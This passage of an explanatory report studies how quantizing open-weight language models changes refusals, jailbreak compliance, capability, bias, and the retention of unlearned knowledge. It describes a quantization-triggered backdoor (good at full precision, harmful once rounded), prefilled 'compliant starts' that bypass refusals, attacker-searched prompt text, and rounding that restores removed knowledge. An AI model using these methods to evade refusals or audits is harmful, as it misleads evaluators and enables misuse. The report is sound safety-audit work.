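With the compliant start, Qwen2.5-3B produced replies that the judge labelled harmful for 18.0 percent of requests at full precision and 24.2 percent at 4 bits. Kaya labelled a sample of replies without knowing which version had written them, and estimated a much larger increase of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33. Kaya and the judge disagreed mostly on replies that hit the 128-token limit. Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to help, whereas the judge tended to count it only if it contained the harmful content itself.

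This result has limited practical importance. As Kaya acknowledges, anyone who can write the start of a local model's reply can also edit out its refusals, so the method is a test of how firmly the model refuses. SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that Kaya used without supplying the start of the reply, is a better guide to accidental harm. At 4 bits, compliance with these requests rose by 3.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.8 for Qwen3-4B, and fell by 5.0 for Llama-3.2-3B.

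The Qwen3-4B results also show that a small sample can lead an audit to overstate a loss of safety. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the model's 4-bit version complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On 400 new prompts, the increase shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Separating the pattern of errors from their size

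Rounding pushed two models in opposite directions, for which there are two possible explanations. Each model may have a weakness that makes any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding push it in the same direction, or the direction may depend on exactly which weights go up and which go down. Kaya separated these explanations by making altered models whose errors were as large as the real rounding errors but followed a different pattern.

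The worked example of rounding at the start shows the idea. Its four weights had errors of 0, −0.02, −0.01 and 0, which can be rearranged or rescaled like this:

| Version | Weights |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.30, −0.08, 0.11, 0.45 |
| Real rounding errors | −0.30, −0.10, 0.10, 0.45 |
| Mirrored: the same errors with opposite signs | −0.30, −0.06, 0.12, 0.45 |
| Shuffled: the same errors on different weights | −0.31, −0.08, 0.11, 0.43 |
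| Halved | −0.30, −0.09, 0.105, 0.45 |
| Doubled | −0.30, −0.12, 0.09, 0.45 |

The real, mirrored and shuffled errors all have the same overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares), about 0.022. Kaya applied these changes to every table of weights that the 4-bit version rounds, and shuffled the errors within each group of 64. Other versions had random noise of the same size instead of the errors.

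All these models were stored at 16 bits, so Kaya first had to check that the 4-bit format itself wasn't responsible. Adding the real rounding errors to the 16-bit weights reproduced both shifts, at +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. The other versions gave these changes in compliance:

| Change to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant start supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
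|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit version | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, average of three | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| Random noise, average of three | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Halved errors | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Doubled errors | +10.7 | −17.8 |

If only size mattered, the shuffled and random versions would have shifted about as far as the real one, and in the same direction. Together they averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Mirroring the errors reversed the sign of each estimate, and scaling them up or down scaled the shift. A simple approximation gives the same pattern:

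    shift ≈ a × (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + … )

Here each E is the rounding error in one weight, each g is the sensitivity of the compliance rate to that weight, and a is the scale, which is 1 for the real errors and −1 for the mirrored ones. Reversing every error changes the sign of the sum. If the errors are random, the positive and negative terms cancel on average, though a single draw can still leave a sizeable remainder. In Llama-3.2-3B, individual draws ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

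The size of the errors may still have some effect of its own. For Llama-3.2-3B, the real version shifted by −10.3 points and the mirrored version by +3.7. Half the difference between them, (−10.3 − 3.7) / 2 = −7.0 points, is the part of the shift that reverses with the errors. Half their sum, (−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3 points, is the part that doesn't reverse, so up to a third of the shift could come from the disturbance itself. The shuffled versions of this model also shifted by nearly half as much as the real one, and six draws are too few to tell why. Neither mirrored result is statistically significant by itself, although each differs clearly from the result for the real version.

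The halved errors in Llama-3.2-3B matter most to anyone who checks quality before release. They worsened the model's text predictions by 0.005 on Kaya's scale, compared with 0.038 for the full errors. The 0.005 change is probably too small for an ordinary quality check to detect, but the model's compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points.

Other methods produce different errors at a similar size, so they offer a second test of the same idea:

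| Method | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant start supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding, groups of 64 | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | broken file, excluded | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in one model and removed it in the other, although its files have the same format and size as those made by plain rounding. The extra half bit per weight doesn't explain Q4_K_M's good results, because plain rounding with groups of 32 also uses 5.0 bits per weight and still made Qwen2.5-3B continue harmful replies 4.1 points more often.

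To learn whether a quantized version still refuses harmful requests, testers have to give it such requests and read the replies, because examining the models' internals hasn't provided a reliable substitute. Kaya measured how far each version's activations had moved along the direction that abliteration removes. The errors from quantization moved them the expected way, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged. Kadadekar found that this direction stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

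An attacker can also exploit the fact that some quantization errors matter more than others. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who trained models to behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized. The uploader who quantizes such a model may not know that anything is wrong.

### Why the audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both made GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B, with opposite results. Kadadekar's version refused harmful requests 20.9 points less often than the original model, while Kaya's complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. They used different conversion software, so the two versions almost certainly contain different rounding errors, and Kaya's experiments suggest that this difference could reverse the result. Kadadekar also tested with AdvBench prompts, which request harmful help openly, while Kaya used jailbreaks, which disguise the request. The same version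 could refuse open requests less often than the original and disguised ones more often. Separating these two possible causes would require testing both versions on both sets of prompts.

Two studies can get similar results when they use the same prompts and similar rounding. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 SORRY-Bench requests and on requests for help with deception. An AI judge labeled the replies. In the table, INT8 and INT4 mean ordinary 8-bit and 4-bit rounding.

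| Version of Qwen3-4B | Harmful requests fulfilled | Deceptive requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| INT8 | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% |
| INT4 | 19.0% | 53.7% |

The INT4 version fulfilled 4.3 percentage points more of the harmful requests, close to the 3.8 points that Kaya found for a later release of the same model. This is weak evidence by itself, because it amounts to 13 extra requests out of 300, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points between two independent samples of that size. The 11-point increase on deceptive requests is harder to attribute to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the milder, morally grey requests in that test are more sensitive to rounding than the blatant ones in SORRY-Bench. AWQ made the model slightly less willing to fulfil harmful requests but slightly more willing to deceive.

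The choice of judge can change the measured fulfilment rate more than rounding does. In a further experiment with Qwen3-4B and SORRY-Bench, the same researchers used a different AI judge, which found that the full-precision model fulfilled 35.9 percent of requests, more than double the earlier figure. INT4 raised this rate by 8.2 points. The researchers also showed that an attacker can search for text that widens the gap to 13.6 points when added to a request, mostly because the full-precision model then refuses more often.

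Methods that look for stock phrases such as "I cannot" can give results that differ even more from those of a judge that reads the whole reply. Kadadekar applied both to the Q4_K_M version of Mistral 7B and got refusal rates 65 points apart. If a study switched methods between two versions, the change of method could easily look like an effect of compression.

Broken output causes a different problem, because a judge can count it as fulfilling a harmful request. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, INT4 raised the measured fulfilment of SORRY-Bench requests from 56.7 to 77.6 percent, but 42 percent of the replies failed a check for repetition, compared with 3 percent at full precision. One request for an insult produced a loop about "insinuating". Since only 58 percent of replies passed the check, the judge must have counted at least 19.6 percent of all replies as fulfilling the request despite failing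 it. Many of these replies would have been useless to someone who wanted help with something harmful.

Results also vary by chance because most chat software uses sampling, which chooses randomly among likely next words. When Kaya ran the full-precision models twice with sampling, the judge's labels differed for 15.1 percent of prompts with Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9 percent with Llama-3.2-3B. Comparing full precision with 4 bits gave only slightly higher figures, 18.1 and 19.4 percent. Prasad and Pal (2026) varied both quantization and the amount of randomness, and also found that safety labels changed between runs. Kaya lists their study among those that found little change at 4 bits, or more refusal in some models.

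Kharinaev and colleagues report that Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) found quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better than their originals. Tech Policy Press' *The model you audit is not the model you ship* describes tests, mainly of bias, in which quantized models kept refusing harmful requests and didn't become overcautious with harmless ones.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) offer part of an explanation. As Kaya summarises their study of sixteen models, quantization shrinks the margin by which a model prefers one choice over another, more for some kinds of decision than others. A model that only just refuses a request has little margin to lose. Razan and Shivam (2026) found something similar when they compared 4-bit rounding with random noise: the refusals that disappeared were the original model's weakest. A test using only blatantly harmful requests may therefore miss changes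 in how a quantized version responds to borderline ones.

The audits agree more closely on milder compression. No Q8_0 version in Kadadekar's study changed refusal by more than 2.6 points, and none of Kaya's 8-bit versions shifted significantly after correction. For Q4_K_M, Kadadekar's largest change was 2.7 points, and neither of the models Kaya tested shifted significantly. But Kaya made those Q4_K_M files without an importance matrix, which is calibration data that llama.cpp can use to guide rounding. Using one would change the rounding errors, so Kaya's result may not apply to files made with one.

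### From small models to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

The largest quantized model in the detailed results above has 8 billion parameters, and the newest is a version of Qwen3-4B from July 2025. Those results don't cover any frontier open-weight model released in 2026, such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

Some evidence suggests that quantization reduces refusal less in larger models. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2, refusal fell by 62 to 68 points at 1 billion parameters and by 21 to 23 at 3 billion. Mistral 7B lost 12 to 16 points. Phi-2 is an exception, losing 55 points despite having nearly 3 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as the largest Llama model tested, and a trend from a handful of small models can't be extended that far.

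Rounding could also change which experts Kimi K3 selects for each token. The small models in these experiments don't select experts, so the experiments can't show whether such changes affect refusal.

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from Superagent.sh, found that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on safety tests than all three large open-weight models. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of quantization, which would require testing two versions of the same model.

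The experiments also cover a narrow range of uses. They mostly use single questions in English, and Kaya cut off replies after 128 tokens. Many people now run models as agents that read files, use software and take many steps towards a goal. Single questions don't test whether an agent can recognise harm that becomes clear only after several harmless-looking steps. Human labels are scarce too. The linguists who worked with Kharinaev and colleagues read replies from one model family, and Kaya was the only person to label replies in the 4-bit experiments.

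The missing experiment for GLM-5.3 would run the same requests through the published weights and a 4-bit copy, with an 8-bit copy to show how much change to expect by chance. It would need far more hardware than the laptops that handled much of the work on small models. For Kimi K3, outsiders can test whether the 2.5-bit copy refuses less often than Moonshot's 4-bit release, but they have no full-precision version to compare that release with.

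## Experiments on capability and bias

A quantized version that refuses harmful requests as reliably as the original can still be a poor release if it has lost too much skill to be useful. Lost skill also affects risk, since a model that is worse at coding is probably worse at hacking. For models with at least 4 billion parameters, careful 4-bit rounding usually lowers scores on ordinary tests only slightly. Below 4 bits, the loss depends heavily on the method, model size and task.

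### Loss of skill at each precision

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested 76 quantized versions from five model families on 11 benchmarks. They measured retention, the share of a model's skill that survives quantization, after subtracting what guessing would earn:

    retention = (quantized score − guessing score) / (full-precision score − guessing score)

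On a test with four options, guessing scores 25 percent. A model that falls from 75 to 65 percent keeps 40 of its 50 points above guessing, so its retention is 80 percent. The table shows average retention for five sizes of Qwen3, all quantized with GPTQ.

| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
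| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Larger models held up better until quantization reached 2 bits, where models of every size collapsed. Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which 3-bit GPTQ lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on five tests from 73.7 to 59.2, while the 70-billion-parameter version fell only from 79.0 to 77.0.

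The quantization method makes a big difference at 3 bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered retention by a median of 43.7 points with plain rounding, 12.7 with GPTQ and 10.8 with AWQ. The drop was only 5.9 points with SPQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Retention also varied by task. The 3-bit Qwen3-8B in the table kept 89.5 percent of its commonsense skill, but only about 77 percent of its knowledge and reasoning.

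To explain these differences, Zhou and colleagues treat rounding as noise added to a signal. They split the signal-to-noise ratio in each part of the model into three terms, on a logarithmic scale:

    signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N

M is large when the rounding errors are small compared with the weights. S is large when the task produces a strong signal, and N is large when the task's activations line up with the rounding errors. For a given quantized file, M is the same on every task but S and N vary, so the same errors can do little damage on one task and a lot on another.

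A model labeled "2-bit" can keep most of its accuracy. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested a version of Qwen3.6-27B with that label, and its score on MMLU-Redux, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent. By the formula above, it retained about 98 percent. The model is almost twice the size of the largest Qwen3 in the table, and the file averages 2.79 bits per weight rather than 2.

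Further training can also recover some of the loss. *Right On Q* (2026) describes a method that trains a 2-bit model on text it generates. On the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the method beat the best competing method by more than 10 points, with the largest gains on tasks that need long reasoning.

### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) found that quantized models often write longer reasoning, even when their scores stay about the same. The table shows average scores on six tests of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, and the change in reasoning length.

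| Version | Qwen3-4B, score | Qwen3-4B, length | Qwen3-30B, score | Qwen3-30B, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72.5 | | 74.8 | |
| Plain rounding, 4 bits | 61.2 | +42.5% | 75.6 | +43.0% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 73.2 | +8.2% | 74.1 | +14.4% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 71.6 | +12.0% | 74.6 | +3.7% |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 45.7 | +276.1% | 68.4 | +32.8% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 67.1 | +48.7% | 74.7 | +19.0% |

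Plain 4-bit rounding left the larger model's score intact but made its reasoning 43 percent longer. The extra length can cancel the gain in speed, because a reply takes as long as its number of tokens divided by the tokens produced per second. In a speed test by Lian and colleagues, 4-bit weights produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. On one set of reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at full precision and 292 seconds at 4 bits.

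Accuracy fell most on hard problems. With 3-bit AWQ, Qwen3-4B's score on a 2025 mathematics competition dropped from 76.7 to 20.0 percent, while its average on three general tests fell by only 3.3 points. The competition has 30 problems and the other tests used 100 questions each, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

Qwen3-30B selects experts for each token, as Kimi K3 does, so its good results at 4 bits are mildly encouraging for the largest open-weight models. However, Kimi K3 has more than 90 times as many parameters as Qwen3-30B.

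These tests require the model to write long answers but not to read long documents, so they don't measure whether a quantized model can still find one fact in several hundred pages of text. A deployer who needs that ability has to test it separately.

### Similar scores from different answers

In Kaya's tests of 8-bit versions, changes in individual replies nearly cancelled out, and the same can happen in capability tests. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. If rounding makes 50 of its correct answers wrong and corrects 48 of its wrong ones, the score falls only from 80.0 to 79.8 percent, even though 98 results have changed. Answers that the model only narrowly preferred are again the most likely to change. Ferrara cites Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), who found that such changes often cancel out in bias tests, which can hide large shifts for particular groups.

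Quantization can also change how a model solves problems while barely changing its score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that could run a program, read the result and revise it up to five times. Each agent made 345 attempts, three on each of 115 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 27 at full precision and 25 with 4-bit AWQ. At full precision, it solved 17 of the 27 without running any code. With AWQ it solved none that way, so it depended entirely on being able to run and correct its programs.

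Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter model built for agents, changed in the opposite direction. It tried to run code on 42.0 percent of problems at full precision and 21.4 percent with GPTQ. Fewer of its failed programs crashed and more gave wrong answers, which are harder for a user to notice.

Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the four models, but a real loss is still possible. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B succeeded in 48 attempts at full precision, 37 with AWQ and 38 with GPTQ, a drop of more than a fifth. The experiment had too few successes to reliably distinguish a loss of that size from chance.

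### Hacking and biology

No published experiment seems to have tested models at several precisions on both ordinary tasks and hacking or biological-weapons tasks. It is therefore unknown whether, as precision falls, dangerous skills decline faster than ordinary ones, more slowly or at the same rate.

The closest evidence concerns security knowledge. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes models that were given specialised security training and then loaded at 4 bits without calibration data. On a set of security tests, the 8-billion-parameter model lost about 4 points on average and the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.8. Both still scored clearly higher than ordinary models without that training, so quantization removed only part of what the training had added.

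Those losses are within the range found for general knowledge. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that 4-bit rounding changed Llama 3.1 8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU by −4.6 points with GPTQ and +1.7 with AWQ. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differ. *AQUA-LLM* (2025) also evaluates quantized models with cybersecurity questions, but answering these is much easier than building a working exploit.

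Rounding a model's weights may reduce its success at long attacks more than at short questions, because long attacks have more steps that can go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and that rounding lowers this to 98.5 percent. Its chance of completing 10 steps without a mistake falls from 90 to 86 percent, but for 100 steps it falls from 37 to 22 percent. The competition mathematics results in Lian and colleagues' tests fit this pattern.

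But an agent that detects its mistakes can correct them, and an attacker can try again. If rounding cut GLM-5.3's success rate against Chrome from about 12 percent to 10 percent and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one full exploit in 20 attempts would fall only from 92 to 88 percent. So a developer can't rely on 4-bit rounding to make a dangerous model safe.

### Frontier skills on one graphics card

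How soon such skills reach ordinary users depends partly on which models their hardware can run. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI later reported that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026, but that figure isn't limited to models that fit on a desktop card.

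The card's 32 GB of memory can hold about 16 billion parameters at 16 bits per weight or 57 billion at 4.5, not counting the KV cache. Quantization lets it hold a model about 3.6 times as large, and the larger model is often the better choice even after its weights are rounded. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' tests, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 85.3 percent on MMLU with 4-bit AWQ. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from a different family scored 70.4 percent at full precision and needed about twice as much memory.

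But Kimi K3 would have to average about 0.09 bits per weight to fit on that card, so the card can run a model as skilled as the largest ones only if developers train a smaller one. AI Engineer (2026) reports that Ahmad Osman expects a more efficient future model, not a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, to match GLM-5.2's capability on one RTX 5090 in late 2027.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

The Tech Policy Press article on quantized models and refusal is Ferrara's own summary of *QuantiBias*. It reports that quantized models passed the usual short safety tests but produced unsolicited stereotypes in 24 to 27 percent of open-ended answers. The article names six models, but in the paper those percentages come from one, Qwen3.6-27B.

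Ferrara used 320 prompts in eight languages, covering 13 social categories such as gender, religion and nationality. In one prompt, a user planning workshops in Lisbon and Havana asks whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city. An AI judge decided whether each reply endorsed a stereotype. The table gives the results with the model's reasoning switched off for the stereotype prompts.

| Measure | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
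|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Unbiased multiple-choice answers | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Stereotyped replies, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stereotyped replies, judged by Qwen3-8B | not run | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

Ferrara didn't run the stereotype prompts on the full-precision model. That model might produce unsolicited stereotypes just as often, so the experiment can't show that compression caused them. It does show that a model can pass refusal and multiple-choice tests and still produce stereotypes about people in ordinary conversation.

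The trend below full precision depends on the judge. With Qwen3-8B as judge, the figure nearly doubles between the first and last quantized versions, but it stays roughly flat with Claude. In a check on 160 items, Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 85 percent, while Qwen3-8B's labels didn't correlate with those of either model. The rise found with Qwen3-8B therefore deserves little weight, and Ferrara calls it provisional.

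A second set of prompts gives better evidence that bias rises below 4 bits. On about 960 prompts per version, the independent judge found biased text in 13.5 percent of replies from the 4-bit Qwen3.6-27B and 23.0 percent from the 2-bit version. Qwen3-8B found a larger rise, from 3.5 to 21.9 percent. These results also include no version above 4 bits, so they don't show whether an ordinary 4-bit copy is more biased than the original.

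Ferrara also tested five smaller models at 8 bits and 2 bits. The independent judge flagged 20 to 30 percent of their replies, and no model's rate differed between the two versions by more than the margin of error. Since 8-bit rounding usually changes behaviour very little, this suggests that much of the stereotyping was already in the original models. But with only 60 replies per version, the test could easily have missed a moderate increase.

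Some replies may have been wrongly flagged as stereotyped. Ferrara lists 48 prompts for which the 4-bit version gave only neutral replies and the 1-bit version gave at least one that Qwen3-8B called stereotyped. The list leaves out any prompts where the change went the other way. An independent judge found no biased content in 10 of the 48. Another flagged reply praised Bolivian and Ecuadorian colleagues for their dedication, as the user had asked.

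Letting the models reason before answering roughly halved the rate for Qwen3.6-27B but barely changed it for Gemma-4-31B, according to Qwen3-8B's labels. A deployer can't assume that a setting that reduces bias in one model will also reduce it in another.

### What the precision labels mean

The Tech Policy Press article also claims that precision labels understate compression "by a factor of three to 14". The paper's measurements show something else:

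| Version | Bits on the label | Measured bits per weight | Excess over the label | Reduction from 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, UD-Q4_K_XL | 4 | 5.235 | 31% | 3.1 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B, UD-IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.789 | 39% | 5.7 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Bonsai Q1_0 | 1 | 1.128 | 13% | 14.2 times |
| Gemma-4-31B, UD-Q4_K_XL | 4 | 4.901 | 23% | 3.3 times |
| Gemma-4-31B, UD-IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.220 | 11% | 7.2 times |

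The files are 3 to 14 times smaller than the 16-bit originals. Their labels overstate the compression, since every file in the table has more bits per weight than its name suggests. This discrepancy matters for the article's policy proposals, under which evaluators would record the precision they tested.

### Bias measured against the original

Marcuzzi and colleagues did test full-precision originals, so their results can show more about what quantization changes. They studied four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, mainly in English. In one test, models were given questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, and were scored on how far they fell back on stereotypes. Llama 3.1 8B's bias score rose from 3.8 at full precision to 7.0 with 4-bit AWQ and 13.0 with 3-bit AWQ. Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.2, 1.6 and 2.2 at the same three settings.

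Ferrara used the same family of questions and found almost no change in Qwen3.6-27B, even at about 1 bit. So whether rounding adds bias seems to depend on the model, and short tests can detect added bias in some models.

Quantization can appear to increase or reduce bias depending on how researchers measure it. One method compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, and a model that prefers the stereotyped sentence in 50 percent of pairs counts as unbiased. With 3-bit AWQ, a Llama-based reasoning model moved closer to 50 percent, from 72.2 to 61.7. Marcuzzi and colleagues found, however, that quantization generally lowered the probabilities of both sentences rather than making models fairer. Stereotypes and unfair choices tended to increase in the text the models wrote, especially at low precision.

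Toxic language became less common at lower precision. When researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B to write toxic text about a group, it did so in 88.9 percent of replies at full precision, 76.6 percent with 4-bit AWQ and 52.4 percent with 3-bit AWQ. Some of the drop at 3 bits may come from reduced capability, because models at that precision also followed instructions less well.

There is less evidence from other languages. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before proposing a repair that leaves selected weights unrounded. Their fairness results are mixed, although they conclude that quantization consistently harms fairness. On a stereotype test in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, where zero means no bias, quantization moved most scores by less than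 0.01. The largest shifts came from Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant, a method that rounds activations as well as weights. Its score moved away from zero by 0.021 in Turkish, 0.019 in Spanish and 0.016 in English. On a separate English test that combines stereotyping with language skill, all five quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored better than the original.

Al Hakim and colleagues compared safety in English, Korean and Arabic, and report that quantization did especially large damage outside English. In Ferrara's tests, Claude also detected more stereotypes at lower precision in Russian, Japanese and Chinese, while the rates for English and German stayed about the same. The prompts differed between languages, which could explain some of that gap. A publisher that tests a quantized version only in English could still miss losses that affect many of its users.

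## Experiments on dangerous knowledge removed before release

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the knowledge, and Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 showed how little it takes for a user to remove the refusals. A developer can try to remove the knowledge before publishing the weights, so that the model is of little use to a misuser even without its refusals. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *KUDA* on the grounds that safety training is shallow and open to attack.

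Developers usually remove dangerous knowledge through unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it can no longer use that knowledge. They normally test the altered model at full precision. If rounding the weights undoes the unlearning, a 4-bit copy can contain knowledge that appeared to be gone in those tests, and the uploader who made the copy may not realise it.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

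Most unlearning methods train the model towards two goals at once:

    total loss = forgetting loss + α × retaining loss

The forgetting loss is high while the model can still reproduce the unwanted material, the retaining loss is high when the model gets worse at other things, and α sets the balance between them. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to assign that text a lower probability than the original model did.

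Developers usually make very small adjustments during unlearning to protect the model's other skills. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that one common unlearning benchmark uses a peak learning rate (the number that scales each training step) of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. The unlearned weights therefore stay close to the originals, and rounding can erase the difference.

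Take the weight of −0.08 from the worked example of rounding at the start, where the scale was 0.05 and every weight between −0.125 and −0.075 came back as −0.10. If the group's scale and minimum stay the same, unlearning has these effects:

| Change from unlearning | New weight | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.080 | −0.10 |
| −0.004 | −0.084 | −0.10 |
| +0.006 | −0.074 | −0.05 |
| −0.040 | −0.120 | −0.10 |
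| −0.050 | −0.130 | −0.15 |

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) states that a change to a weight must exceed half the scale, here 0.025, to survive quantization. This threshold is exact only for a weight in the middle of its interval. The weight in the table is near the upper boundary, so a change of +0.006 moves it into the next interval, while a change of −0.040 leaves it in the same one. Only a change as large as the whole interval is certain to alter the code.

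Mishra and Mehreen compared the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after it unlearned a set of news articles. About 83 percent of the weights hadn't changed, and the average change was 0.00003. With one scale for each table of weights, 99.94 percent of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning at 4 bits, and 99.00 percent did at 8 bits. Most 4-bit files use a separate scale for each small group of weights, so their rounding intervals are narrower and more of the changes would survive.

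Rounding is less certain to undo unlearning than these percentages suggest. If weights are spread evenly across their rounding intervals and unlearning moves each one by a hundredth of an interval, about one weight in 100 crosses a boundary. Each weight that crosses jumps a whole interval, 100 times as far as unlearning moved it, so the average movement is the same as before rounding. Rounding thus replaces many tiny changes with a few large ones, and some of the forgetting may survive.

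### Forgotten news and novels

Zhang and colleagues appear to have been the first to show in detail that 4-bit rounding can bring unlearned knowledge back, although they cite an earlier study by Kolbeinsson and colleagues of how unlearning and compression interact. They took models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and tried to make them forget that text in six ways, using gradient ascent or NPO, each alone or with one of two retaining losses. One loss continues ordinary training on text that the model should keep, and the other penalises predictions on that text that differ from the original model's.

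The table shows how closely the models' answers to questions about the news articles matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 4-bit versions use plain rounding.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Gradient ascent, with continued training | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent, with prediction penalty | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
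| NPO, with continued training | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| NPO, with prediction penalty | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |

At 8 bits the models had still forgotten the articles, but at 4 bits they knew nearly as much about them as the original model quantized to 4 bits. AWQ and GPTQ gave similar results. The 8-bit result shows that the share of unchanged weights is a poor guide to behaviour. Mishra and Mehreen found that 99 percent of the 8-bit weights were unchanged after gradient ascent with continued training, yet the forgetting produced by that method survived 8-bit quantization in this experiment.

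Across the methods with a retaining loss, Zhang and colleagues report that models kept an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. The second figure may overstate the recovery, because they seem to compare each 4-bit model with the 4-bit original, which had itself lost some knowledge. For example, one model's score for reciting the novels rose from 13.0 at full precision to 75.6 at 4 bits. The higher score is 89 percent of the 4-bit original's, as they report, but 76 percent of the full-precision original's, which is still a large recovery.

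This failure could look like an improvement in an ordinary quality check. With gradient ascent and the prediction penalty, the model's score on news it was supposed to remember rose from 23.1 at full precision to 45.8 at 4 bits, because rounding also reversed the damage that unlearning had done to its other knowledge. Only gradient ascent without a retaining loss showed no recovery, but it had left the model unable to answer any of the questions it was supposed to get right.

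Two proposed remedies had limited success. Zhang and colleagues used a larger learning rate but changed only the parts of the model most involved with the unwanted text. On the novels, this cut one 4-bit model's knowledge score from 33.7 to 4.8, but the full-precision model's score on general factual questions fell from 6.7 to zero. Mishra and Mehreen trained the unlearned model to give outputs at least a set distance from the original's. They claim that this preserves forgetting at 4 bits. Even with their best settings, however, the news score was 20.5 at 16 bits and 47.4 at 4 bits, which is hardly better than the 49.5 without the remedy.

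### Larger changes to fewer weights

Unlearning should survive rounding better if it makes large changes to a few weights instead of tiny changes to billions. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach by retraining one table of weights in one or a few layers, so that the model responds to questions about the forgotten subject by explaining that it can't answer.

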